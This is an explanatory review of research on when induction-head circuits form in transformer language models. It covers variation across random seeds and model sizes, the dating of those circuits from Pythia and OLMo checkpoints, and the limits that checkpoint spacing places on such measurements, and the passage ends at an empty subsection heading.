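# Variation across random seeds and model sizes in when in-context learning circuits form

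## Induction circuits, random seeds and gradient flow

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, units that gather information at each position from the positions before it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps to improve the predictions.

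Models learn most things gradually, but the ability to continue a passage that has begun to repeat itself appears rather suddenly, early in training, when attention heads in two different layers begin to work together. Some developers, notably those of the Pythia and OLMo model families, have released weights saved at many points during training, so outsiders can look for the step at which this happened. They can also study whether that step changes with the random seed or the size of the model, and why.

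### How an induction circuit completes a pattern

After the five-token sequence "red 4 blue 7 red", the natural next token is 4, because 4 followed red earlier. A single attention layer has trouble finding it because the head has to get from the last red to the 4, and these two positions initially share no information. Transformers solve this with two heads, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer.

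The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends at every position to the position just before it and copies information from there into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream is the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. After this head acts on a sequence that begins "red 4 blue 7", the vector at the second position encodes both the current token, 4, and the token before it, red. The vector at the fourth position likewise encodes 7 and the preceding token, blue.

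The later head is the induction head. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it could attend to, and it puts most of its attention where the query and key match. At the fifth position, the query encodes red. The keys come from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the second position's key matches because the token before it was red. The first position's key does not match because, although the token there is red, no red token came before it. The induction head then copies the identity of the token at the second position, which raises the model's score for 4 as the next token. The two heads together form an induction circuit.

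Induction heads follow the rule that A B … A leads to B, whatever tokens A and B are, so they work even on nonsense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) therefore defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. On such a sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output makes that token more likely to be predicted next. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to that token in this test.

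An induction circuit works in three steps. It attends to the preceding token, matches on it and copies the result. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a close match to these steps in the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer. Of the 19 numbers that described the weights throughout training, only three ended up large, one for each step.

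In ordinary models, the induction circuit is usually a group of overlapping circuits, which need not all form at the same time. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a small image-labelling task. All eight heads in its second layer showed some induction-like behaviour, three heads in the first layer served as previous-token heads, and the connections between the layers were many-to-many. Removing the strongest induction head after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads compensated.

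### Copying a pattern and learning a task

The term "in-context learning" covers two abilities, and a formation time means something different for each. Olsson and colleagues used the term to mean that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference between the loss (the model's prediction error) at the 500th token and at the 50th. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which the model handles a new case of a task after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

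In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attributed few-shot learning mostly to function vector heads rather than induction heads. The outputs of function vector heads carry a compact encoding of the task, a kind of encoding described earlier in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), however, reported that disabling just 1% of the induction heads substantially damaged few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt argue that some heads do both jobs. In their models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads did about as much damage as disabling random heads.

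Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded every token an induction circuit could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended 66% below that of a normally trained model. On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. The main comparison used one seed per condition, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model must learn to copy before it can learn few-shot tasks. The time an induction circuit forms is best read only as the time a model learns to copy patterns.

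### The claim of an abrupt, early change

The idea that these heads appear abruptly and early comes from Olsson and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, who examined 34 transformers throughout training. Some were small models with one to six layers, some of which lacked the feed-forward layers (MLPs) that normally sit between attention layers. Others were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A few had an altered attention mechanism.

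In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token stayed below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), then rose within a narrow window to about 0.4 and remained there for the rest of training. In the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply, and the training loss showed a visible bump where it fell faster than before or after. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed none of these changes.

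The altered models provide stronger evidence than these correlations. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a trainable way to mix the previous token's key into the current one, which is what a previous-token head would otherwise have to do. One-layer models with this change did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than unaltered ones. At least in small models, then, the timing depends on how hard the circuit is to assemble.

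Olsson and colleagues found that induction circuits formed within a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion in their small models, though later papers usually cite the single figure of 2.5 billion. They could date the change more precisely in the small models, whose weights they saved every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. They saved the full-scale models at doubling intervals. One snapshot fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, in most of these models, at about 4.3 billion, so the snapshots can't show when a circuit formed between those two points.

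The change does not always happen at 2.5 billion tokens. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) cite earlier work that put it anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, and they find that the timing varies with the amount of text a model processes per step.

Olsson and colleagues analysed one run of each model, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Their results show that the transition is common across architectures and sizes, but not how much its timing would vary if the same model were trained again.

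### What a seed fixes

Computers produce "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the number that starts the formula. The same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. In language model training, these numbers determine the starting weights and the order of the training data.

A single seed may control both the initial weights and the data order, or each may have its own. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small Pythia models with new seeds for both. They prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order" because a new seed changes more than when the model sees each piece of text. The Pythia software shuffles whole documents before cutting the text into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed also changes which pieces of text end up side by side in a sequence.

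A network's starting weights may affect when its induction circuit forms. Before training, no head is a previous-token head or an induction head, but by chance some heads begin nearer to those roles than others. Singh and colleagues trained a small network repeatedly from the same initial weights, each time with all but one of the second-layer heads switched off throughout. Every head could learn the task alone, but the sudden drop in loss came at a different time for each. The head that learned fastest alone also emerged first and became strongest when all eight trained together. The experiment compared heads within one small network, not separate runs of a language model, but it shows that random differences in starting weights can be enough to shift the drop.

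Data order can also affect when the circuit forms. At each step, the training program takes a batch, a small sample of the data, and computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient differs slightly between batches, so two runs that begin with identical weights but see different batches will drift apart from the first step, and one may form the circuit before the other.

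### Gradient flow, saddles and plateaus

One step of plain gradient training has the form θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηgₖ. Here θₖ stands for all the model's weights after k steps, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and gₖ is the gradient computed on the current batch. Gradient flow is an idealisation of this process. It replaces the batch gradient with the gradient of the average loss over all the data, and it shrinks the steps until the motion becomes continuous:

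dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

L(θ) is the average loss at weights θ, ∇L(θ) is its gradient, and t is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weights move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, at a speed equal to the size of the gradient. The equation includes no batches or randomness.

Gradient flow can slow down for a long time near a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. The simplest example resembling a two-part circuit has two weights, a and b, and the loss L = ½(1 − ab)², which is zero when ab = 1. The gradient is zero at a = b = 0, because changing either weight alone does nothing while the other is zero, but raising both together lowers the loss. A run that starts exactly at zero never moves. If both weights start small and positive, they grow very slowly at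 first, because each grows at a rate set by the other. The smaller they are at the start, the longer this slow phase lasts. It appears on a graph of the loss as a plateau, where the loss barely changes before a sudden drop.

An induction circuit plausibly has this character, since a previous-token head does little for prediction without an induction head to read its output, and an induction head has nothing to match without a previous-token head. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the loss plateaued before the circuit formed, then fell to nearly zero. During the plateau, the network had learned to guess between the two labels present in its input, which gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. They suggest only that the plateau "may be indicative" of a saddle, and this caution is fair because plateaus can have other causes.

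Muşat and colleagues went further and wrote out the gradient flow equations for an induction head, using three weights that correspond to the circuit's three links. They assumed that every weight starts at zero, as an approximation of small random values. Under that assumption, all runs on a given task are identical and the circuit forms at the same time in each, so the equations can't predict how formation time varies across seeds.

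More generally, when the loss is smooth, the gradient flow equation has exactly one solution from each starting point, so the formation time is a fixed function of the starting weights, T(θ₀). If a random seed sets θ₀, T varies only because θ₀ varies. Under gradient flow, two runs with the same starting weights and different data orders would therefore have identical formation times. Real language model runs differ in both starting weights and data order, and each step follows a noisy gradient. It is therefore an open question whether differences in starting weights alone, under gradient flow, would produce as wide a spread in formation times as real runs show.

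## Dating a circuit from saved checkpoints in Pythia and OLMo

Researchers determine a circuit's formation time after training ends. They run the same test on every saved checkpoint, plot the results against training steps, and apply a rule that reduces the curve to a single number. Different tests and rules can give different formation times for the same run, sometimes far apart. The checkpoint grid, the set of steps at which the developer saved the weights, also limits the measurement, since only saved weights can be tested.

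### From an attention pattern to a date

The usual starting point is the prefix-matching score. On a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact copy, the score of head h in layer l is

PS(l, h) = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head pays from position i to position j. The token at position i last appeared at position i − n, so position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed it. Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50. At position 51, where the second copy begins, the formula counts attention to position 2; at position 52 it counts attention to position 3, and so on. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores between 0.01 and 0.02.

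That chance level is higher when the model can only read short passages. In a simulation of random attention, Aoyama and colleagues found that a head must score above 0.72 to beat chance (at the 1% level) if the model reads four tokens at a time, but only above 0.16 if it reads sixteen. A fixed cutoff such as 0.3 could therefore be above the chance threshold for one model and below it for another.

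The highest score of any head at each checkpoint gives one curve per model. The curve is nearly flat at first, climbs steeply and then levels off, so it is fitted with three straight segments. The formation time is the first knot, where the flat segment meets the climbing one, so it marks the beginning of the change. Other researchers have used the steepest point of the curve or the first point above a cutoff, both of which usually come later on the same curve.

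Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applies a cutoff to a ratio instead of a raw score. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B in random filler, with A repeated later. Xu divides a head's attention from the second A to B by the head's average attention to the other positions. A head counts as an induction head when this ratio, its selectivity, reaches 50. With about 250 other positions, a ratio of 50 means that roughly a sixth of the head's attention goes to B.

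The cutoff of 50 is strict, and it doesn't follow from how the circuit works. Xu also measured the ratio for randomly chosen target positions to see how large it gets by chance. At five checkpoints of a Pythia model, 99% of these ratios were below about 2. A head can therefore be clearly above the noise well before it counts as an induction head, and a cutoff of 10 would give an earlier date.

A head can attend to the right token without the model predicting it. The head still has to copy the token, and its contribution has to outweigh everything else that affects the prediction. Aoyama and colleagues therefore also measured how much each head's output raises the correct token's score, and how often the whole model ranks that token first. In their example, a 125-million-parameter model, all the curves rose at about the same time, with the share of correct predictions slightly behind the others.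 The correct token can move from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second without changing that share.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, date the prediction itself. In one of their tests, the prompt is a run of digits from 1 to 9 followed by the same run as far as 8, and the correct continuation is 9. If x is the prompt, y* the correct token and p_t the model's probabilities at step t, the formation time is the smallest t for which

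argmax_y p_t(y | x) = y*

The circuit's date is the first point in training at which the correct token is the model's top prediction. Assuming that the token stays the top prediction from then on, which checks on the Pythia models supported, a binary search can find this point. The search tests a checkpoint in the middle of training, then one in the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and continues until two neighbouring checkpoints remain. About eight tests are enough to search 154 checkpoints. The date is then set at the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails the test and the first that passes.

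Each date comes from one prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues note that emergence times vary slightly across prompts. Digits are also a less pure test than random tokens, since a model may predict 9 after 8 for other reasons. Baherwani and colleagues do, however, link the date to attention heads. They recorded the heads' attention patterns at the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, leaving its weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the jump in the probability of the right answer. Two of those heads had changed from almost uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern.

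On a single run, the first knot should normally give the earliest of these dates and the top prediction the latest. Attention can be strong even when prediction is poor. On Xu's sequences, the best heads in finished one-billion-parameter models easily pass the 50-fold cutoff, but the models predict B correctly only about 4 to 5% of the time. The top-prediction rule would give no formation time for most of those sequences. Comparisons between runs therefore need the same test and the same rule.

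### What falls between Pythia's checkpoints

Pythia is a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents containing about 300 billion tokens. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the developers saved the weights at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, which gives 154 checkpoints per run. The retrained models were saved at the same steps, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

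Pythia's checkpoints are an unusually detailed record of training, but only one, at step 2,000, falls within the window when in-context learning circuits are expected to form. Olsson and colleagues put this window at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for full-scale models, which corresponds to Pythia steps 1,192 to 2,384.

| Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints (steps) | Tokens (billions) | Later step divided by earlier step |
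|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 0.54 and 1.07 | 2.0 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 1.07 and 2.10 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.10 and 4.19 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 4.19 and 6.29 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 and 11,000 | 20.97 and 23.07 | 1.1 |

Statisticians call data censored when they show only that an event happened between two observations, before the first one, or after the last. Suppose an induction circuit is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000. It could have formed anywhere in between, so its date is uncertain by a factor of two. If the circuit forms at step 1,010 with one seed and at step 1,990 with another, both get the midpoint date of 1,500, which hides a nearly twofold difference.

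The spacing of checkpoints can also make similar seeds look different. If one run forms its circuit at step 990 and another at step 1,010, the true gap is 2%. But dating each circuit to the midpoint between the checkpoints on either side puts the first at step 756 (between 512 and 1,000) and the second at step 1,500 (between 1,000 and 2,000), about twice as late.

Variation between runs goes unnoticed when they all form the circuit between the same two checkpoints. If formation times were spread evenly between steps 1,000 and 2,000, their standard deviation would be 1,000/√12, or about 289 steps, and their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) would be 19%. The runs would all receive the same date, so the measured variation would be zero. For formation times spread evenly between steps 10,000 and 11,000, the coefficient of variation would be under 3%, so Pythia's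 checkpoint spacing is much better for dating capabilities that appear late.

A careful analysis can use the intervals themselves instead of their midpoints. Let F(t) be the probability that a run has formed the circuit by step t. A run that fails the test at step 1,000 and passes at step 2,000 then contributes F(2,000) − F(1,000) to the likelihood, the probability of the data under an assumed distribution. A run that still fails at the end of training, step 143,000, contributes 1 − F(143,000). This avoids false precision and keeps the runs that never form the circuit, whose exclusion would make the average look too early. But it can't recover when within an interval a circuit formed, so if all ten runs fall in one interval, a spread of 1% fits the data as well as a spread of 10%.

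Fitting a curve gives dates that look more exact, but the spacing of the checkpoints still limits their precision. The first knot in a Pythia model should fall near step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, according to the relation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted between timing and the amount of text per step. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so a date in that gap depends on the assumption that the score follows straight lines between the points. Aoyama and colleagues saved the weights of their own models every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. Even on this schedule, a checkpoint sometimes comes at twice the token count of the one before it.

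### Where the OLMo checkpoints begin

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops OLMo and publishes its data and code along with the weights. Researchers studying induction heads have examined OLMo 1B-0724, a one-billion-parameter model from July 2024, more closely than any other OLMo release. In its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), Ai2 promises a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps, starting at step 1,000.

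Sources disagree about how much text the model had read by the first checkpoint. Xu gives 2 billion tokens, while the example checkpoint name on Ai2's model card gives 4 billion. The lower figure fits the rest of the record, since 3.05 trillion tokens over 1,454,000 steps comes to 2.1 million per step. Aoyama and colleagues used the 4 billion figure for the OLMo models they considered and left the family out of their study because they thought the transition had probably already happened. If the first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, it is less clear that the transition had already happened, but a circuit that forms at 1 billion would still be in place before it.

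OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes much later, at step 5,000, after 20 billion tokens, according to Xu. That is eight times the token count usually cited in later papers for induction heads. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

Ai2 later released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a series of checkpoints specifically for studying early training. They come from a newer one-billion-parameter model and were saved at step 0 and then every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the first checkpoint after step 0 comes at roughly 2.1 billion tokens. The series therefore adds the untrained model but no checkpoints between 0 and 2.1 billion tokens, and a circuit that forms in that interval can only be dated to somewhere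 within it.

Ai2 produced the series after the official run by training again from the same starting weights, and warns that the two runs aren't identical because large-scale training is not fully deterministic. Comparing them could in principle show how much the formation time varies between runs with the same starting weights. But the two runs have public checkpoints in common only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and by step 10,000 the models had already trained on 21 billion tokens.

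The seeds in the OLMo 2 release don't show how the onset of induction heads varies between runs. Ai2's code repository lists seeds such as 2662 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but they belong to a second stage of training that starts from the final weights of the first, and the induction heads had already formed in that shared first stage. For the newer Olmo 3 family, Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* describes how to list and load pretraining checkpoints, with step 10,000 as the example. Whether those checkpoints can date the onset depends on how early the list begins, and comparing seeds also depends on whether it covers more than one run from scratch.

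*DataDecide* (2025) is the closest of these suites to a seed study, with models of up to one billion parameters, 25 training corpora and three random seeds. It was built to test how well small experiments predict which data will produce the best large models. It can date induction heads only if it has enough checkpoints in the first few billion tokens. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of how much formation times vary. If those times are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With ten seeds, as in Pythia, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

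### Three models of a billion parameters

Xu's June 2026 preprint is the most detailed study of induction heads in the OLMo family so far. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B-0724 and OLMoE at about ten checkpoints each, spaced at increasing intervals during training. Each model had one training run, so Xu presents the results as a record of those particular runs.

Three or more heads passed the 50-fold cutoff by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures don't establish that Pythia formed its circuit first, because the first available OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and its circuit may have formed at any time before that. The OLMo figure may also be late, since the sample has no checkpoints between 10 and 23 billion tokens.

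Even the Pythia figure depends on which checkpoints were tested. In the main comparison, Xu skipped from step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to step 3,000 (6.29 billion) and noted that finer checkpoints would be needed in between. Pythia has two, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Xu tested step 1,000 when measuring noise separately, and the most selective head there already had a ratio of 125, so at least one induction head had passed the cutoff by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the headline figure.

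The date of the first head in OLMo is also unclear. One of Xu's tables shows a member of the final circuit passing at 2 billion tokens, the first checkpoint, but the discussion of how the circuit changes dates the first head to about 10 billion. The earlier figure would place the onset before that checkpoint. If the later one is right, the onset falls between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and the intermediate checkpoints could narrow it down.

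Xu also used the participation ratio to look for an earlier sign that a head is specialising. This ratio measures the effective number of dimensions along which a head's output varies across test sequences. For Pythia's strongest induction head, it rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still showed no special attention to B. Xu describes this as a roughly 12-fold lead in tokens over the 50-fold cutoff, but the size of the lead is doubtful because it relies on the date of 6.3 billion tokens for that cutoff. The participation ratio also rises in heads that later develop other functions, so it can't replace a test for induction.

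#### The training data

Xu treats comparing Pythia with OLMo as a test of training data, and comparing OLMo with OLMoE as a test of architecture. The second comparison requires OLMo and OLMoE to share a corpus, and Xu states that both were trained on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web text. This is wrong for OLMo 1B-0724, which was trained on Ai2's own collection, Dolma 1.7, according to Ai2's model card.

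This error doesn't affect the dates, but it does invalidate the explanations for them. OLMo and OLMoE differ in data as well as architecture, and OLMoE also trains on about twice as many tokens per step. Pythia and OLMo differ in data and in context length (2,048 and 4,096 tokens). None of the gaps between the three models can therefore be attributed to a single cause.

#### Heads that join and leave the circuit

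The OLMo checkpoints are much more useful for the period after formation because they span trillions of tokens. Xu compared the heads that passed the cutoff when induction heads first appeared in the sample with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for both Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30 to 100.

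The same overlap can arise in different ways. OLMo kept all its early heads and gained others, including one whose selectivity ratio rose from 1 to 56. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head's rose from 25 to 165. Pythia also lost early heads and gained later ones. Even so, most of the final heads qualified early in training, with about two thirds doing so by 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE.

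Some of the heads that stopped being induction heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Sinks became common long after the induction heads had formed. In OLMo, they made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next sampled checkpoint, at 264 billion. In OLMoE, they increased more gradually and passed half of all heads at 419 billion tokens. Xu reports that reaching a majority of sinks took 11.5 times as many tokens as reaching three induction heads in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE. OLMoE's induction heads were already present at its first checkpoint, so its true ratio is probably higher.

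A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to copying, so Xu switched off the fading heads and measured the effect on the model's predictions. When Pythia's induction heads first appeared in the sample, accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points if the three heads that would later fade were removed. By the end of training, all three had become sinks and no longer contributed to copying, as removing them changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

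OLMoE's strongest fading heads instead became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than the token after it. Removing one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large part of the 4 to 5% that remained and much more than removing random heads from the same layer did. With accuracy so low, a single random comparison can swing by several points, so Xu compared each result with four to eight random removals. A cutoff on the induction pattern alone would miss this head, so a change in the list of induction heads overstates the change in the circuit. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, and a second OLMoE training run might not have them.

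The OLMo checkpoints can therefore show that induction heads persist as a group over trillions of tokens while individual heads appear and disappear. They miss too much of early training to date the first heads precisely. Each model was also trained from scratch only once, so the checkpoints can't be used to measure how much the timing varies between seeds. The ten-seed Pythia runs are better suited to that, even with a twofold gap between checkpoints at the critical point.

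## How far runs of the same model differ in timing

Pythia runs that differ only in their seed develop previous-token heads at about the same step, but they learn to copy a string of digits at very different steps, and some of the small ones never learn it. One researcher described the first result as "striking" regularity, while another group concluded from the second that capabilities emerge at random. They studied almost the same set of models, so the disagreement must come from which events they timed and how they timed them.

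### Fifty runs of Pythia

The models are Pythias retrained by van der Wal and colleagues, along with the originals. Together they make fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes. Every run used the same hyperparameters, code and training documents. The seed changed only the starting weights and the batch composition, so either could explain a difference between two runs.

The runs developed alike in most respects. Their accuracy on the easier multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000, as did the accuracy of simple classifiers that predict parts of speech, named entities and other linguistic properties from the models' internal vectors. Van der Wal and colleagues did not look for induction heads, but they pointed out that step 1,000 is close to the 2.5 billion tokens usually cited from Olsson and colleagues. They suggested that core functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless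 of model size or seed.

The multiple-choice results don't locate that stage very precisely. To save computing time, van der Wal and colleagues tested step 1,000, step 3,000, and then every 10,000th step. A run that began to improve at step 1,100 would look the same as one that began at step 2,900.

Their training maps give a finer comparison. At every checkpoint, they computed statistics of the weights, such as overall magnitude and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five unobserved states. A stable run passes through the states in order, so the four steps at which it changes state can describe its timing. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each of these steps across seeds, in thousands.

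| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In the three smallest sizes, the coefficient of variation is 10 to 14% for the first change and under 3% for the last. At 160M, all ten runs made the first change at the same checkpoint, step 2,000. The neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps away, so the standard deviation of zero means only that all ten runs changed between the same two checkpoints.

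Timing varies much more among the 410M runs. The standard deviation of the step at which they first change state is larger than the mean. Since no run can change state before step 0, a few very late runs must account for this spread, and at least one of the eight must have first changed state after step 40,000. These timings describe the weights as a whole, and van der Wal and colleagues do not tie them to any circuit. They suspect that the early changes of state happen too uniformly across seeds to reveal much about when circuits form.

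The table leaves out seeds 3 and 4 at 410M because those runs were unstable. Their training loss spiked, their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they returned to earlier states. No other run among the fifty did this. Instability doesn't determine whether a run learns to copy, though. In a follow-up test, Baherwani and colleagues list seven of the ten 410M runs as copying correctly on every prompt they tried. The seven include seed 4 but not seeds 2 and 8, which had no loss spikes.

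### When the runs' predictions diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs give to the next token. They used five of the Pythia seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. If two runs assign the distributions p and p′ in some context, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

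KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / p′(s)], summed over every possible next token s

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over contexts and pairs of runs, and tracked the average through training.

Until about step 16, every run gives all tokens roughly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs become more alike because they all learn to predict tokens by how common they are, with little use of context. From step 256 to step 2,000, they diverge sharply as they start to use context. After that, they slowly become more alike again, though the smallest models hardly do. The loss falls throughout, so each run gets closer to the true distribution of the text even while the runs diverge from each other.

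The seeds begin to reconverge at step 2,000, as the in-context learning score rises. Fehlauer and colleagues define this score as how much easier the 500th token is to predict when the model sees 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. They take the rise as a sign that induction heads are forming, so on their account the seeds diverge mostly before these heads form and begin to reconverge once they do.

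The order is not certain, because Fehlauer and colleagues used the score to infer when induction heads arrived and did not measure any heads. Their checkpoints in this stretch were also far apart, at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so two events that seem to coincide could differ by nearly a factor of two in training steps.

Their curves also can't show whether some runs formed the circuit before others. If some did, the divergence would rise while only those runs could predict repeated text with confidence, then fall once the others could too. But runs that formed the circuit at the same step could diverge just as much for other reasons, such as learning different word associations first. At 410M, the average also includes seed 3, one of the two unstable runs.

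### Previous-token heads across seeds

To date the first half of the induction circuit, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

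where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head pays from token i to the token just before it. Trott averaged the score over sentences from ten English stories and took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint, which gives one curve per run.

The curves had much the same shape in all 36 runs, staying low until around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and then rising. A single smooth function of the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all sizes and seeds. The average correlation between two runs of the same size was 0.99. The choice of text also made little difference in the 14M runs, where attention began to change around the same step on every story.

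The runs may still differ in timing despite these figures, because Trott tested few checkpoints after the onset. Trott reports 16 checkpoints but lists only 15 different ones: Pythia's 12 up to step 1,000, then steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Step 1,000 is listed twice, and the second mention is probably a misprint for a later step. At best, Trott tested only one checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 50,000.

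On such a grid, two runs can correlate highly even when their timing is very different. For example, attention might jump from 0.1 to 0.8 at step 1,100 in one run and at step 40,000 in another. If no tested checkpoint lies between steps 1,000 and 50,000, the two measured curves are identical and their correlation is 1. An extra checkpoint at step 2,000 would lower the correlation only to 0.83. Correlation also ignores scale, so two runs whose heads peak at 0.5 and 0.9 can correlate perfectly.

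Trott's results also hint that some runs did differ. The correlations between runs of the same model size have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Since no correlation can exceed 1, that much spread requires at least one pair of runs to correlate at about 0.9 or lower, unless the standard deviation is a misprint.

#### All the checkpoints of the smallest model

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, filled most of the gap for Pythia-14M by testing nine seeds at all 154 checkpoints. They studied ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means the meat, so they measured how strongly each head attends from "lamb" to "marinated".

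The clue always comes directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head scores highly on this test. The strongest head in the original 14M run behaved like a previous-token head. When Rivière and Trott separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". A second head in the same layer still attended to the clue, so the test also detects heads that do more than attend to the previous token, but it is similar to Trott's measure.

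In all nine runs, the largest change in attention fell between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This rules out the kind of delay that Trott's grid could have hidden, at least for the strongest heads in these nine runs. Pythia has no checkpoints inside that interval, so the coefficient of variation of the nine timings could be anywhere from zero to about 35%. Nine runs are also too few to rule out occasional late runs. If 28% of possible runs fell outside the interval, a sample of nine would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

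Van der Wal and colleagues mention an older set of ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each. Those runs could narrow the range if enough of their checkpoints fall early in training.

The Pythia runs may agree in timing partly because every seed uses the same learning-rate schedule. Baherwani and colleagues, who copied the Pythia recipe for some of their own runs, raised the learning rate over the first 1,430 steps. If the rate rises in a straight line from zero, the sum of the learning rates so far, which is the measure of training time in gradient flow, grows with the square of the number of steps. A run that needs 20% more training time to form a head would then need only about 10% more steps. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that this warm-up period may distort what they observed early in training.

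#### Where the heads form

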